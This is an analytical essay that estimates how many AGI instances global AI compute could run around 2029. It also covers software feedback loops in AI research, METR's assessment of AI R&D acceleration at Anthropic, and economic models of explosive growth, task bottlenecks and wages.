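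A few months earlier, *How Many Digital Employees Can Global Compute Power Support?* (2026), published on the personal website 01.me, put the figure much lower, at 6.8 million in March. It defines a digital employee as an AI that can take a rough request, plan the steps and keep working until the job is done. Most of the difference may come from the estimates' different dates. If agent capacity grew 4.6-fold a year, the rate Li found, 6.8 million would become nearly 100 million by the end of 2027. Threefold annual growth would give 46 million. Both projections are within Epoch AI's range for frontier models.

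### The published estimates side by side

| Estimate | Compute counted | Cost or pace of one unit | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Karnofsky, 2022 | Training run of the first human-level AI | About 10¹⁴ FLOP/s (reconstructed) | Several hundred million copies for a year |
| Davidson, 2023 | GPT-4's training chips | 10¹³ FLOP/s | 300,000 copies |
| Aschenbrenner, June 2024 | Inference chips around 2027 | 100 tokens a minute, flat cost per token | 100 million human-equivalents |
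| Amodei, October 2024 | Training chips around 2027 | 10 to 100 times human speed | Millions of instances |
| Dean, 2025 | 6% of the leading company's compute, end of 2027 | 500 words a second | 1 million copies |
| Epoch AI, October 2025 | OpenAI's inference chips | 0.8 to 8 million tokens a workday | 7 million workers |
| 01.me, March 2026 | The world's | Not known | 6.8 million digital employees |
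| Chan and colleagues, 2026 | One leading developer's | 500,000 tokens a day of research | 20 million researchers |
| Li and Bye, October 2026, frontier models | All AI chips shipped 2025 to 2027 | About 0.2 to 1 GB300 | 30 to 170 million agents |
| Li and Bye, October 2026, cheaper model | All AI chips shipped 2025 to 2027 | About 0.02 GB300 | 1.9 billion agents |

Several of the results are in the millions, but they measure different things, so the agreement is weak evidence for any of them. Dean's million copies produce about 670 million tokens a second, over 200 times as many as Davidson's 300,000 copies. Li and Bye count all new chips worldwide, while Epoch AI's 2025 study counts only OpenAI's. The last five estimates are also based on current models, not an AGI.

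### A worked estimate for the end of 2029

Suppose one developer builds the first AGI at the end of 2029, the middle date in the earlier example on training compute. To count its instances in the first months, a forecaster can start from what frontier agents cost to run in 2026 and adjust for the greater cost of an AGI:

> Instances = world stock × developer's share × share running the AGI × 2026 agents per H100e ÷ rise in compute per task

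An instance here is enough computing power to do work at the pace of one 2026 frontier agent. An AGI that reasons for ten times as long, or makes ten attempts in parallel, therefore counts as a tenth of an instance.

| Input | Low | Middle | High | High result ÷ low result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| World stock of AI chips (H100e) | 200 million | 384 million | 860 million | 4.3 |
| Developer's share of the stock | 10% | 15% | 25% | 2.5 |
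| Share of its chips running the AGI | 30% | 40% | 80% | 2.7 |
| Frontier agents per H100e in 2026 | 0.35 | 0.85 | 2 | 5.7 |
| Rise in compute per task since 2026 | 100-fold | 6-fold | None | 100 |

The middle figure for the stock comes from the slower projection used earlier. The low figure assumes that capital spending stays at its 2026 level while chips keep getting more cost-effective, and the high figure assumes that chip sales keep growing 2.5-fold a year. A developer could reach a 25 percent share if OpenAI and Anthropic kept expanding faster than the industry, and could run the AGI on 80 percent of its chips if it stopped most other research.

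Dividing Epoch AI's 30 to 170 million agents by the reconstructed 84 million H100e gives the range of agents per H100e. The middle value is the geometric mean of the two results. These figures are based on real agents, so they already allow for utilisation, long inputs and limited memory. The estimate assumes that later chips run as many agents per H100e as a GB300 does.

In the middle case, the developer has 58 million H100e and uses 23 million of them for the AGI. Those chips could run about 20 million 2026 frontier agents. Each AGI instance needs six times as much compute as one of those agents, so the same chips could run 3.3 million instances.

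Counting working hours alone, 3.3 million instances would equal about 14 million full-time employees. But the amount of work they finish also depends on how fast each one generates tokens. NVIDIA gives benchmark results for agents at 20 and 60 tokens a second. At those speeds, and assuming as before that a human workday of software tasks takes 2.5 million tokens, the instances would do the work of about 3 to 10 million people.

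The reuse rule gives an independent check. The training run in this example uses 4 × 10²⁷ FLOP over 100 days. At 20 tokens per parameter, it processes about 115 trillion tokens, and the same chips could generate 40 million tokens a second if generation were as efficient as training. Generation is two to ten times less efficient, so the chips could run 80,000 to 400,000 instances at 50 tokens a second each. The run needs a little over a million H100e, which would support about 160,000 instances at the middle estimate of compute per instance above, within the range from the reuse rule.

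Most of the difference between 160,000 and 3.3 million instances comes from counting the developer's whole inference fleet, which is about 20 times the size of the training cluster. If the AGI later ran on 80 percent of the world's chips and each instance used the same amount of compute, the count would be about 44 million.

### Which input matters most

Setting every input to its low value gives 21,000 instances, and setting every input to its high value gives 340 million. Neither is a sensible forecast, because the errors would all have to point the same way. If the errors are independent, some of them will cancel, and the forecaster can combine them like this:

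> ln(combined factor) = √(sum of [ln(factor for each input)]²)

Each factor measures how much the result changes when one input moves from its middle value to its low or high value. The combined factor is about 21 on the low side and 10 on the high side, which gives a range of roughly 150,000 to 33 million instances around the middle estimate of 3.3 million.

The rise in compute per task accounts for about three quarters of the uncertainty, measured by its share of the sum of the squared logs. The number of frontier agents per H100e accounts for 11 percent, the chip stock for 8 percent, and the developer's two shares for about 3 percent each.

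Better chip forecasts would therefore narrow the estimate very little. The top of the combined range is now about 200 times the bottom, and knowing the exact stock of chips in 2029 would reduce that ratio only to about 165. Narrowing the range for compute per task from a hundredfold to tenfold would reduce it to about 33. Researchers would need to measure how much compute the best models use on jobs that take people days or weeks, and how quickly that amount falls after a model first succeeds.

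The errors may not be fully independent. A developer that reached AGI early by letting a model reason at great length would have fewer chips and need more compute for each task. Both would lower the number of instances, so the true range probably extends further down than the formula gives.

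## Carrying the count forward when AI does the research

In the worked estimate, one developer has 3.3 million instances in the first months after AGI. That number could grow even if the developer bought no more chips, because the instances could do AI research. Better algorithms would reduce the compute each instance needs or make it better at research, and the stronger workforce would then find further improvements. Whether this software feedback loop speeds up or fades out depends mainly on how quickly improvements get harder to find.

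### The simple model

Economists describe the loop with the equation for algorithmic progress used earlier, with total research input R in place of experimental compute:

> Rate of improvement in A ∝ A^(1−β) × R^λ

A is the efficiency of the software, β measures how quickly new improvements get harder to find, and λ measures how much additional research input helps. The returns parameter r is λ ÷ β. When research input grows steadily, efficiency ends up growing r times as fast, so forecasters can estimate r from history, as Davidson explains:

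> r = growth rate of algorithmic efficiency ÷ growth rate of research input

If research input doubles every year and efficiency quadruples, efficiency doubles twice for each doubling of input, and r is 2.

Once AI does the research, doubling the software's efficiency lets the same chips run twice as many AI researchers. Suppose λ is 1, so that twice as many researchers make progress twice as fast. Each doubling of efficiency then takes 2^(1/r) times as much work as the one before, but there are twice as many researchers to do it. The first doubling in the table takes six months.

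| r | Work for each doubling, relative to the last | First doubling | Second | Third | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 4 times | 6 months | 12 months | 24 months | 42 months |
| 1 | 2 times | 6 months | 6 months | 6 months | 18 months |
| 2 | 1.4 times | 6 months | 4.2 months | 3 months | 13 months |

Three doublings would turn 3.3 million instances into 26 million in every row, but in the first row they would take three and a half years. With r at 2, the doubling times shrink so fast that their sum never exceeds 21 months, so the formula gives infinite efficiency by then. Real software must have some limit, so r would have to fall before that point.

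The statistician I. J. Good argued in 1965 that a machine able to design better machines would certainly cause an intelligence explosion. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* disputes this. Even if AI took over all AI research, progress could still slow down, as it does in the first row.

### Cheaper copies and better copies

The simple model assumes that a gain in efficiency increases the number of AI researchers by the same factor. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) instead assumes that a 1 percent improvement in technology yields η percent more AI research from each unit of compute. Growth then accelerates only if r × η is greater than 1.

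Better training methods alone might give an η of about one half. At 20 training tokens per parameter, training compute rises with the square of model size, so a developer that becomes four times as efficient at training could rebuild the same AGI at half the size and run twice as many copies. An eightfold gain would raise the count from 3.3 million to about 9 million instead of 26 million, and growth would accelerate only if r exceeded 2. Methods that directly reduce the compute needed to run a model would raise η.

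The developer could also use the gain to build a more capable AGI, which matters if people still do part of the research. Suppose people must do a tenth of the work on every project. Unlimited AI labour could then make research at most ten times as fast. Adding copies would not raise that limit, but making them more capable could, because they might take over some of the remaining human tasks.

*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* includes a rough test of whether the loop can already sustain an acceleration. It uses the Epoch Capabilities Index, Epoch AI's combined score from many benchmarks. The loop is strong enough if each additional point on the index makes AI research at least 15 percent more productive. Engineers' reports of how much AI helps them imply a gain of about 9 percent per point since coding agents appeared. Over ten points, that would make research 2.4 times as productive,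 short of the fourfold gain required. The gain per point has been rising recently, so the loop could pass the threshold later.

### Compute for experiments

AI researchers have to test their ideas, and large tests need chips. Labour and compute are substitutes if researchers can make up for a shortage of chips with careful design and small experiments, and complements if every good idea eventually needs a large test. The elasticity of substitution, σ, measures how easily one can replace the other. It is above 1 for substitutes and below 1 for complements.

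The table shows how much effective research a developer gets when labour increases and compute stays fixed, with both inputs weighted equally.

| σ | 10 times the labour | 100 times the labour | Unlimited labour |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 (complements) | 1.8 times | 1.98 times | 2 times |
| 1 | 3.2 times | 10 times | No limit |
| 2 (substitutes) | 4.3 times | 30 times | No limit |

Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, worked out when software progress would become explosive with a fixed amount of compute. If σ is above 1, r must exceed 1, as in the simple model. If σ is 1, r multiplied by labour's weight must exceed 1, so with equal weights r must exceed 2. If σ is below 1, an explosion requires improvements to get easier to find as software gets better. They consider this implausible because a fixed group of human researchers could then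 cause an explosion without any AI.

They estimated σ from the choices of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. Over that period, compute became much cheaper relative to researchers' pay. Companies that can easily replace labour with compute should have responded by using far more compute per employee, and these four did. A 1 percent rise in wages relative to the price of compute was associated with about 2.6 percent more research compute per employee, which gives a σ of 2.58.

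But cheap FLOP may not be what researchers need, because an informative experiment takes more compute as the best models get larger. Whitfill and Wu therefore ran a second version that used the number of experiments near the size of the largest models as the input. This gave a σ of −0.10. The theory doesn't allow negative values, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero, and a σ of zero would make experiments and labour perfect complements.

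The two versions disagree because the price of compute fell while the price of a near-frontier experiment rose faster than wages. In both, companies spent a growing share of their research budgets on compute. A growing share is a sign of substitutes when the input has become cheaper, and of complements when it has become more expensive.

The data are too limited to show which version is right. There are only 27 observations, each covering one company in one year, and the headcounts include sales and operations staff. Whitfill and Wu had no direct figures for research compute, so they assumed it was always a third of training compute, based on a press report about OpenAI in 2024. Epoch AI has since found that OpenAI's experiments and other research that year used more compute than its final training runs. An error in the ratio would not matter if the true ratio were constant. But assuming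 a fixed ratio also keeps the number of near-frontier experiments constant in the data, so the second version's data could not show companies trading experiments for people. Whitfill and Wu warn that the second version's estimate in particular could be badly wrong.

A σ of 1 is a reasonable working assumption given such weak evidence. More AI labour then always helps, but with diminishing returns.

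### The case for a software-driven acceleration

In *Will AI R&D automation cause a software intelligence explosion?* (2025), written for the research group Forethought, Eth and Davidson argue that the loop could overcome diminishing returns. They base this on how much past research effort has improved AI algorithms, which suggests that r could be above 1. According to Whitfill and Wu, a 2024 study by Ege Erdil and colleagues also found this possible, though the evidence was mixed across fields. In an illustration by Davidson where r is above 1, software improvement takes off within five to eight months of full automation, without new chips.

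Eth and Davidson consider two further obstacles: training a new model takes months, and experiments use a lot of compute. They reply that better algorithms have historically made both experiments and training runs more efficient. In their account, each round of improvements could make the next round of tests faster, so progress could keep accelerating.

This reply depends on which models the experiments require. If researchers can learn what they need from models of a fixed capability, a twofold gain in efficiency lets them run twice as many experiments. If they need experiments close to the size of the latest model, the gain doesn't help, because the developer uses the better algorithms too, training a more capable model with all its compute. Whitfill and Wu make this point about their second version.

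A forecaster can estimate r from the rates of algorithmic progress given earlier. Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, an AI safety group, uses a model that gives labour a weight of 0.55 and compute 0.45. In this model, if a company's research staff doubles each year and its research compute quadruples, its combined research input grows by a factor of 2^0.55 × 4^0.45, or about 2.7, annually.

| Algorithmic progress per year | r | r × labour's weight |
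|---|---|---|
| 2-fold | 0.7 | 0.4 |
| 5-fold | 1.6 | 0.9 |
| 12-fold | 2.5 | 1.4 |

With fixed compute, progress accelerates if the value in the last column is above 1. At the central rate of fivefold a year, the value is just below 1. If λ is 1, each doubling would then take about 5 percent longer than the last, so growth would be nearly steady. The value reaches 1 at about 6.2-fold a year, which is well within the uncertainty about algorithmic progress. This threshold would be higher if η were below 1.

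Dividing by the growth in staff alone overestimates r, because it counts gains from additional compute as gains from researchers. At the fivefold rate, it gives 2.3 instead of 1.6.

### METR's assessment of Anthropic

The most detailed evidence on how much AI already speeds up AI research is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). A METR team equivalent to about two and a half full-time people spent eleven weeks at Anthropic. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that the team interviewed about fifteen employees and studied internal data on benchmarks, training compute, headcount and AI use. METR took no payment, though Anthropic supplied free tokens. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) notes that METR did not have unrestricted access to Anthropic's systems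 or unreleased models.

Anthropic had the right to redact anything that was not public, and it removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, saying it wanted to avoid helping other AI developers. The redacted material includes estimates of algorithmic progress and details of bottlenecks, which outsiders would need to estimate r. Anthropic also cancelled a planned check of how it divided its compute between capabilities and safety.

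The main published measurement uses Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. METR found that scores rose 1.9 times as fast after October 2025 as they did between March 2024 and October 2025, with a 95 percent interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable analyses gave 1.1 to 2.9, and including models from all developers lowered the estimate to 1.4. METR suggests that Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, or that Anthropic tunes its models to benchmarks less than its competitors do.

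Including unreleased models changes the result. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, points out that the public models alone could fit a single jump when Anthropic introduced Claude Mythos, followed by progress at the old pace. The internal models are much harder to explain that way.

METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as before on well-specified tasks, but would not be surprised if the true multiple were near 1.3 or 3. A year earlier, METR's *Forecasting the Impacts of AI R&D Acceleration* (2025) had asked experts how likely a threefold acceleration in effective compute was by 2029. The experts' median answer was 20 percent, and the median among people with strong forecasting records was 8 percent.

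METR tentatively guesses that AI accounts for about 80 percent of the current acceleration. It is confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause, but thinks other factors contributed when the acceleration began in late 2025. One may have been Anthropic's move to large-scale reinforcement learning, as nostalgebraist suspects. METR also found that AI could not yet make major contributions on its own to the most important parts of training, so the acceleration so far comes from human researchers working with AI agents.

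According to Brinsa's *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026), Anthropic put the speed-up at less than a factor of two in its public August risk report, but said in the private version that it was plausible the true figure was higher. METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from one of the private report's indicators. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR judged it plausible that Anthropic's models had crossed the company's early warning threshold by mid-July.

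METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) offers more direct evidence on one kind of work, from a small experiment. Participants had eight hours to speed up a program that further trains a model, and METR randomly gave them either Claude Fable 5 or the older Claude Opus 4.6. People with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match what people with Opus 4.6 achieved in eight, a 1.8-fold speed-up. The gain over working without AI could be larger, since both groups used a model. But most research has no measure of success as clear as a program's running time.

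### What a twofold acceleration implies about researchers

Cotra (2026) argues in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* that researchers must have sped up far more than twofold. Capabilities depend on training compute as well as algorithms, and AI has not made training compute grow faster, so the whole acceleration in capabilities has to come from algorithms.

At the central rates used earlier, training compute grows 3.3-fold a year and algorithms improve fivefold, so effective compute grows 16.5-fold. For effective compute to grow twice as fast, that factor must be squared, to about 270-fold a year. Training compute still grows only 3.3-fold, so algorithms must improve about 82-fold, which is 2.7 times their normal pace on a log scale. Cotra uses a range of two to three times.

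Algorithmic progress in turn depends on both labour and experiments. Cotra assumes the two matter equally, so the pace of progress rises with the square root of labour. Making algorithms improve two to three times as fast therefore takes four to nine times as much labour. Because faster progress also uses up the easy ideas sooner, Cotra thinks it may take about ten times as much labour today.

A tenfold uplift here means that work proceeds as if every researcher had ten hours for each hour that passes, for thinking and meetings as well as coding. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* defines uplift similarly, and Greenblatt wrote there that even a fourfold uplift was very unlikely. Anthropic's staff informally estimated their own uplift at about twelvefold, which is close to Cotra's figure, but people often misjudge how much time a tool saves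 them.

Code output gives a lower bound on how much coding agents have raised researchers' productivity. Anthropic's contributors merged eight times as much code a day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021 to 2024. Kwa (2026), a researcher at METR, calculated that if the code was as good and as concise as before, coding agents alone must have made researchers more than twice as productive. There is still a wide gap between this twofold lower bound and a tenfold increase.

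Cotra then considers what happens if the acceleration compounds: better models would speed up researchers further, who would then build the next models sooner. In a simple extrapolation, AI becomes far more capable than any human (superintelligence) within a year.

METR's published data show that scores have risen faster since October 2025, but they cannot show whether the acceleration is compounding, because a one-time increase in pace from AI would also make scores rise faster. Cotra's best counterargument is that ideas keep getting harder to find, so even a steady faster pace requires a growing uplift from AI. METR saw no bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year, but Anthropic redacted the analysis behind that finding. Compounding would also require a stronger feedback loop than *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* estimated in September, so an extrapolation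 to superintelligence within a year is better treated as a fast scenario than as a central forecast.

### How much of the acceleration came from research compute

METR ruled out faster growth in training compute, but compute for experiments could also have sped up progress. In *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, Tadepalli (2026) argues that accounting for experiment compute reduces AI's share of the acceleration to less than half.

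Tadepalli uses Greenblatt's model:

> Software progress ∝ labour^0.55 × research compute^0.45

If AI makes researchers ten times as productive, they have ten times as many ideas to test. If additional compute costs the same as before, the company gets the most progress for its money by increasing research compute tenfold too. On a log scale, AI then accounts for 55 percent of the gain and compute for 45 percent. Dividing METR's 80 percent in these proportions attributes 44 percent of the acceleration to AI and 36 percent to research compute, with the remaining 20 percent due to other causes.

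The result depends on how easily Anthropic could get more compute. Barlark's *Anthropic's Acceleration Had a GPU Budget* (2026), an AI-written summary of Tadepalli's post, reports that AI's share would return to 80 percent if each doubling of research compute made further compute about 2.5 times as expensive, which the formula confirms. At that rate, a company whose researchers became ten times as productive would only double its research compute.

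Anthropic's spending suggests that the true share lies between the two figures. Research compute can explain an acceleration only if it grew faster than before. But the company's compute spending has kept growing about fourfold a year, in line with You's finding, and R&D's share of it has risen only slightly. Research compute therefore cannot have grown tenfold beyond the earlier trend. However, training runs hardly grew during this period, so experiments may have received most of the new compute.

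Part of the disagreement is about how to divide credit between AI and additional research compute, since Anthropic would have had less reason to buy that compute if AI had not produced more ideas to test. But a forecast with no new chips requires separating the two effects. If software progress is 2.7 times its normal pace and AI accounts for 80 percent of the speed-up on a log scale, AI alone would make progress 2.2 times as fast as normal. If AI's share is 44 percent, the figure falls to about 1.5.

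### How scale dependence affects r

Compute would stay nearly fixed in a software feedback loop, so estimates of r based on past progress are too high if they include gains that depended on larger training runs.

Davidson argues that the error is probably small. In the earlier invented example, holding compute fixed lowers the yearly gain from 3.3-fold to 2.5-fold. This lowers r by about 24 percent, regardless of how fast research input grows. An r of 1.6 would fall to 1.2, which could matter when the estimate is close to the threshold.

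Comparing more often shrinks the error, because compute has less time to grow between comparisons. In Davidson's example, compute triples in a year, so it grows by about a third in three months. With the same degree of scale dependence, quarterly comparisons would make r only about 7 percent too high. Davidson guesses that AI companies measure their progress every few months. If so, scale dependence only slightly weakens the case for a software explosion.

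Companies could settle the matter by publishing the efficiency gains they measure at a fixed level of training compute. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* calls for two more kinds of data: how companies divide R&D spending between staff, data, experiments and running AI researchers, and what share of technical advances AI produces. These would show how fast research input is growing, the other quantity needed to calculate r.

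None of this would reveal σ directly. *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* argues that without new evidence, experts will keep disagreeing. A randomised trial like METR's could give researchers the same problem and the same AI but different amounts of compute. If teams with a tenth of the chips made nearly as much progress, compute would be a weak bottleneck. The trial would have to run for months to capture ideas that work only in large training runs.

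### The count one year after AGI

A forecaster can combine these estimates to project the number of instances after a year in which the developer adds no chips. Earlier evidence supports a fivefold yearly fall in the cost of running a fixed capability. At that pace, 3.3 million instances would become 17 million. If AI made software progress 1.5 times as fast, the cost would fall 11-fold (5^1.5) and the count would reach 37 million. At 2.2 times the normal pace, it would reach about 114 million.

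The best central assumption is 17 to 37 million. AGI should be a better researcher than the AI of 2026, but the normal pace of progress relied on research compute growing every year, and AI labour would first have to make up for the loss of that growth. The instances doing research would also use chips that could do other work.

By comparison, the world's chip stock grows about 1.9-fold a year in the slower projection. Even without acceleration, better software would add more instances in that year than new chips would.

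## From instances to labour and economic output

Turning a count of instances into an economic forecast requires comparing it with the human workforce. In the worked estimate, one developer's first 3.3 million instances do the work of 3 to 10 million people. In a similar comparison for OpenAI in 2025, Epoch AI noted that 7 million digital workers would be too few to transform the economy even if they could fully replace people, because the world has hundreds of times as many human workers.

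The AI workforce could quickly catch up with the human one, though. If the AGI ran on 80 percent of the world's chips, its 44 million instances would do the work of 40 to 130 million people. With the chip stock growing 1.9-fold a year and the compute needed to run each instance falling fivefold a year, that workforce would grow 9.5-fold a year. It would overtake the world's roughly 3.5 billion human workers in one and a half to two years.

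### The argument for explosive growth

Growth is usually called explosive if world output rises by more than 30 percent a year, about ten times the recent rate. In *Explosive growth from AI automation*, Erdil and Besiroglu (2023) set out the case that AI could cause such growth. Labour limits output today because a country can use its income to build more factories but not to create more workers. AI would remove that limit because higher output would pay for more chips, which would run more AI workers, which would raise output again.

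The argument has five premises:

1. AI can replace people in nearly all the work the economy needs.
2. Investment can expand the AI workforce quickly.
3. An AI worker costs little enough for this investment to pay off.
4. Other inputs, such as machines, energy and land, do not run short.
5. Governments and customers allow AI to do the work.

Erdil and Besiroglu calculated how cheap an AI worker must be. In their simplest model, technology stands still, a 1 percent increase in labour raises output by 0.7 percent, and the economy invests a fraction s of its output. Growth exceeds 30 percent a year if:

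> Cost of building one AI worker ≤ $150,000 × s^(10/7)

If the economy invests 20 percent of its output, as Western countries have often done, the threshold is about $15,000. Erdil and Besiroglu roughly estimated that the actual cost was also $15,000, based on 2023 chip prices and Carlsmith's estimate of the compute needed to match the human brain.

The first AGI would probably cost more. In the worked estimate, doing one person's work takes about 2 to 8 H100e. If an H100e costs $50,000 in 2025 and chips become 30 percent more cost-effective each year, each worker would cost $40,000 to $135,000 at the end of 2029. With running costs falling fivefold a year, the figure would drop below $15,000 in 7 to 16 months. A high initial cost would therefore delay explosive growth by about a year without ruling it out.

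Growth could also accelerate if AI did the research that improves technology. In Erdil and Besiroglu's model, this happens if:

> b + r > 1

Here b is the percentage by which output rises when machines and AI workers both increase by 1 percent, so b is 1 if doubling both doubles output. The returns parameter from the previous section, r, is about 0.32 for the US economy as a whole, far lower than the estimates for AI software. Even so, growth would accelerate with b as low as 0.69.

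Erdil and Besiroglu put the odds of widespread automation and explosive growth by 2100 at about even. They warned against being more confident because the argument applies growth models far outside the conditions in which economists have tested them.

### When the remaining tasks cap output

The most disputed premise is that AI can replace people in nearly all work. If it can't, the effect on output depends on the elasticity of substitution σ, here between tasks instead of between researchers and compute.

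Suppose an economy consists of equally important tasks, each with the same number of workers. AI then supplies 100 times as much labour for every task it can do. If it automates a share a of the tasks and people stay in the others, output becomes:

> Output relative to before = [a × 100^ρ + (1 − a)]^(1/ρ), where ρ = (σ − 1) ÷ σ

| Elasticity σ | 30% automated | 90% automated | 90% automated, displaced workers move | 100% automated |
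|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 1.2 times | 2.7 times | 26 times | 100 times |
| 0.6 | 1.7 times | 19 times | 63 times | 100 times |
| 2 | 14 times | 83 times | 87 times | 100 times |

With σ at 0.3 and 90 percent of tasks automated, the remaining human tasks limit output to 2.7 times its old level, and even unlimited AI labour wouldn't raise it further. Moving workers would. If all displaced workers move into the remaining tenth of tasks, each of those tasks has ten times as many workers and output rises 26-fold. Such a move may be unrealistic if the remaining tasks require years of training or physical skill.

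Output can also grow very fast before it reaches a cap. If displaced workers move to the remaining tasks, raising automation from 30 to 90 percent multiplies output almost 16-fold, even with σ at 0.3. Spread over ten years, that is 32 percent growth a year. If the workers don't move, growth is only 9 percent a year. Both figures exclude the time needed to build the machines and buildings for the additional work.

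### Epoch AI's GATE model

Epoch AI's *GATE* (2025) simulates the whole chain from AI investment to economic growth. Its first part converts spending on chips and research into effective compute. The next part determines which tasks AI can do, with larger training runs automating more of them, and how much labour it supplies for each one:

> Digital workers on a task = compute running the task ÷ compute needed to match one person at it

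The last part combines digital workers, people, machines and natural resources into output, some of which pays for more chips and research. An imaginary planner chooses all the investments to maximize the value of people's consumption over time.

Users can change how much effective compute full automation takes, how early partial automation begins, how quickly research gets harder, how much it costs to expand chip production rapidly, and how well tasks substitute for one another. The last of these is set by ρ, which defaults to −0.65, making σ about 0.6.

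Potlogea and Ho (2025) report in *AI and explosive growth redux* that, with GATE's default settings, growth can exceed 20 percent a year once AI can do 30 percent of tasks, and passes 30 percent a year when AI can do 50 to 70 percent. The example above helps explain how growth can be so fast despite the bottlenecks. With σ at 0.6, automating 30 percent of tasks raises output 2.4-fold if displaced workers move to the remaining tasks. If that takes four years, growth averages 24 percent a year. GATE's high growth rates therefore depend heavily on how quickly automation happens.

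Potlogea and Ho tried to slow growth in the model by adding three assumptions. Investors were unsure whether AI could ever do more than 30 percent of tasks, developers captured only part of the value of their research, and displaced workers could not change tasks. Growth was still 12 percent a year when AI had automated 40 percent of tasks, and it became explosive around full automation.

The default simulation also has the world economy growing 23 percent in 2027, which Potlogea and Ho, who worked on the model, consider extremely unlikely. It implies that the world should have invested $25 trillion in AI in 2025, about a quarter of world output. Accounting for investors' uncertainty and for benefits they don't capture lowers this only to 15 percent. Potlogea and Ho could not identify the main reason actual investment is so much lower, and they acknowledge that investors may see something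 the model leaves out.

One likely reason is that GATE lets AI replace people in physical work without robots. The *GATE* paper (2025) lists other omissions that could make growth look too fast, including shortages of training data and the time people need to retrain. But the model leaves out progress in technologies other than AI, which would make growth faster. Epoch AI describes the results as conditional on the chosen assumptions and does not treat them as its own forecasts.

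Among outside critics, the economist Ben Golub asked for a clearer account of how the cost of running a model grows with its size, and that relationship is also among the most uncertain inputs to a count of instances. Another critic, commenting on *On not feeling the AGI*, pointed out that GATE in effect has only one consumer good. In a real economy, people would not want unlimited amounts of whatever AI makes cheap. They would spend more of their income on things that remain expensive, and slow progress in producing those things would hold back growth, which economists call a Baumol effect.

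### The weak-link forecast

In *Past Automation and Future A.I.*, Jones and Tonetti (2026) use a similar task-based model with σ = 0.3 and get much slower growth. They call the tasks that hold back output "weak links".

Some evidence supports their choice of σ. A review of many studies put the elasticity between capital and labour at about 0.3, and more recent estimates range from 0.4 to 0.7. In their model, σ must be lower than this elasticity because companies can also replace labour by automating more tasks. They also point out that the share of US business income paid to computers fell from 4.3 percent around 2000 to 3.0 percent, even though computers became far more powerful. When tasks are complements, an input that becomes abundant earns a smaller share of income. But all this evidence comes from machines that could do only some of the work people do.

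Jones and Tonetti calculate what would happen if AI became infinitely productive at some tasks and nothing else changed:

> Output relative to before = (1 ÷ (1 − those tasks' share of GDP))^(σ ÷ (1 − σ))

Software makes up about 2 percent of US GDP, so unlimited free software would raise GDP by less than 1 percent. All cognitive labour is estimated to make up about a third of GDP. The case covering all cognitive labour is the closest to AGI as defined here, since AGI need only do work at a computer.

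| Elasticity σ | Output with unlimited cognitive labour | Added growth per year over ten years |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 1.2 times | 1.8% |
| 0.6 | 1.8 times | 6.3% |
| 0.75 | 3.4 times | 12.9% |

The results of a simulation by the research organisation RAND fall within this range. In the simulation, AI that could completely replace workers raised yearly GDP growth by an average of 3.8 percentage points more than AI that only assisted them. The median difference was 2.6 points.

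The formula keeps the set of automated tasks fixed, but most past growth came from automating new ones. Jones and Tonetti estimate that if US businesses had automated no further tasks after 1950, they would have lost 87 percent of their productivity growth from then to 2023. Their full model therefore lets automation spread to new tasks and speed up research. If machines keep improving at their historical pace, incomes in 2060 are only 13 percent higher than they would be with constant growth. If machines throughout the economy improve as fast as they have in the computer industry, growth approaches 10 percent a year by 2040. Incomes in the model then become infinite before 2060, unless some essential tasks always need people.

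### Replies to the weak-link forecast

Coey (2026) objects in *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other* that the model spreads new ideas equally across all tasks. A task that held back the whole economy would be extremely profitable to automate, so companies would aim their research at it. The model also has no digital workers whose numbers grow through investment, and its settings come from decades when no such workers existed. Coey concedes that suggesting these changes is much easier than building a model that includes them.

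Others accept the bottlenecks but expect automation to overcome them sooner. In *Weak links and limits to economic growth* (2026), Bayesian Investor expects growth of at least 30 percent by 2040 for this reason. According to *Bridging Distant Ideas* (2026), a model by Davidson and colleagues also allows runaway growth despite bottlenecks if automation advances quickly enough. In *A.I. and Our Economic Future* (2026), Jones agrees that growth would accelerate once AI had automated the vast majority of weak links, but expects this to take a long time.

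The dispute is therefore mostly about how long the last tasks will take to automate. The number of AGI instances is a poor guide to that, because many of those tasks are physical. Millions of AI engineers could design better robots, but somebody would still have to build factories, produce the robots and test them in homes and on building sites. This makes explosive economic growth within a year or two of AGI unlikely, even if the number of instances grows tenfold a year. A forecast of 5 to 10 percent annual growth for the first several years is easier to defend, since it requires only that cognitive work substitute moderately well for other work.

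### How the cost of compute limits wages

Restrepo (2025), in *We Won't be Missed*, studies an economy in which AI can do every kind of work, given enough compute, and the supply of compute keeps growing. He calls work a bottleneck if the economy cannot keep growing without more of it, as with energy production. Other work, such as live entertainment, is supplementary. He shows that AI eventually takes part in all bottleneck work. If all work is of this kind, output becomes:

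> Output = A × (total compute + compute needed to replicate all human work)

A is the output that one unit of compute produces. Human labour now adds to output just as more chips would, so a person's wage equals the value of the compute their work saves. If two H100e can do an accountant's job and each rents for $5 an hour, no employer will pay an accountant more than $10 an hour.

Wages need not collapse as soon as AGI exists, because scarce chips would become more expensive. If the accountant's work is worth $60 an hour, companies would pay up to $30 an hour for each of the two H100e. Chip rents would fall only once there were enough chips to do most of the valuable work.

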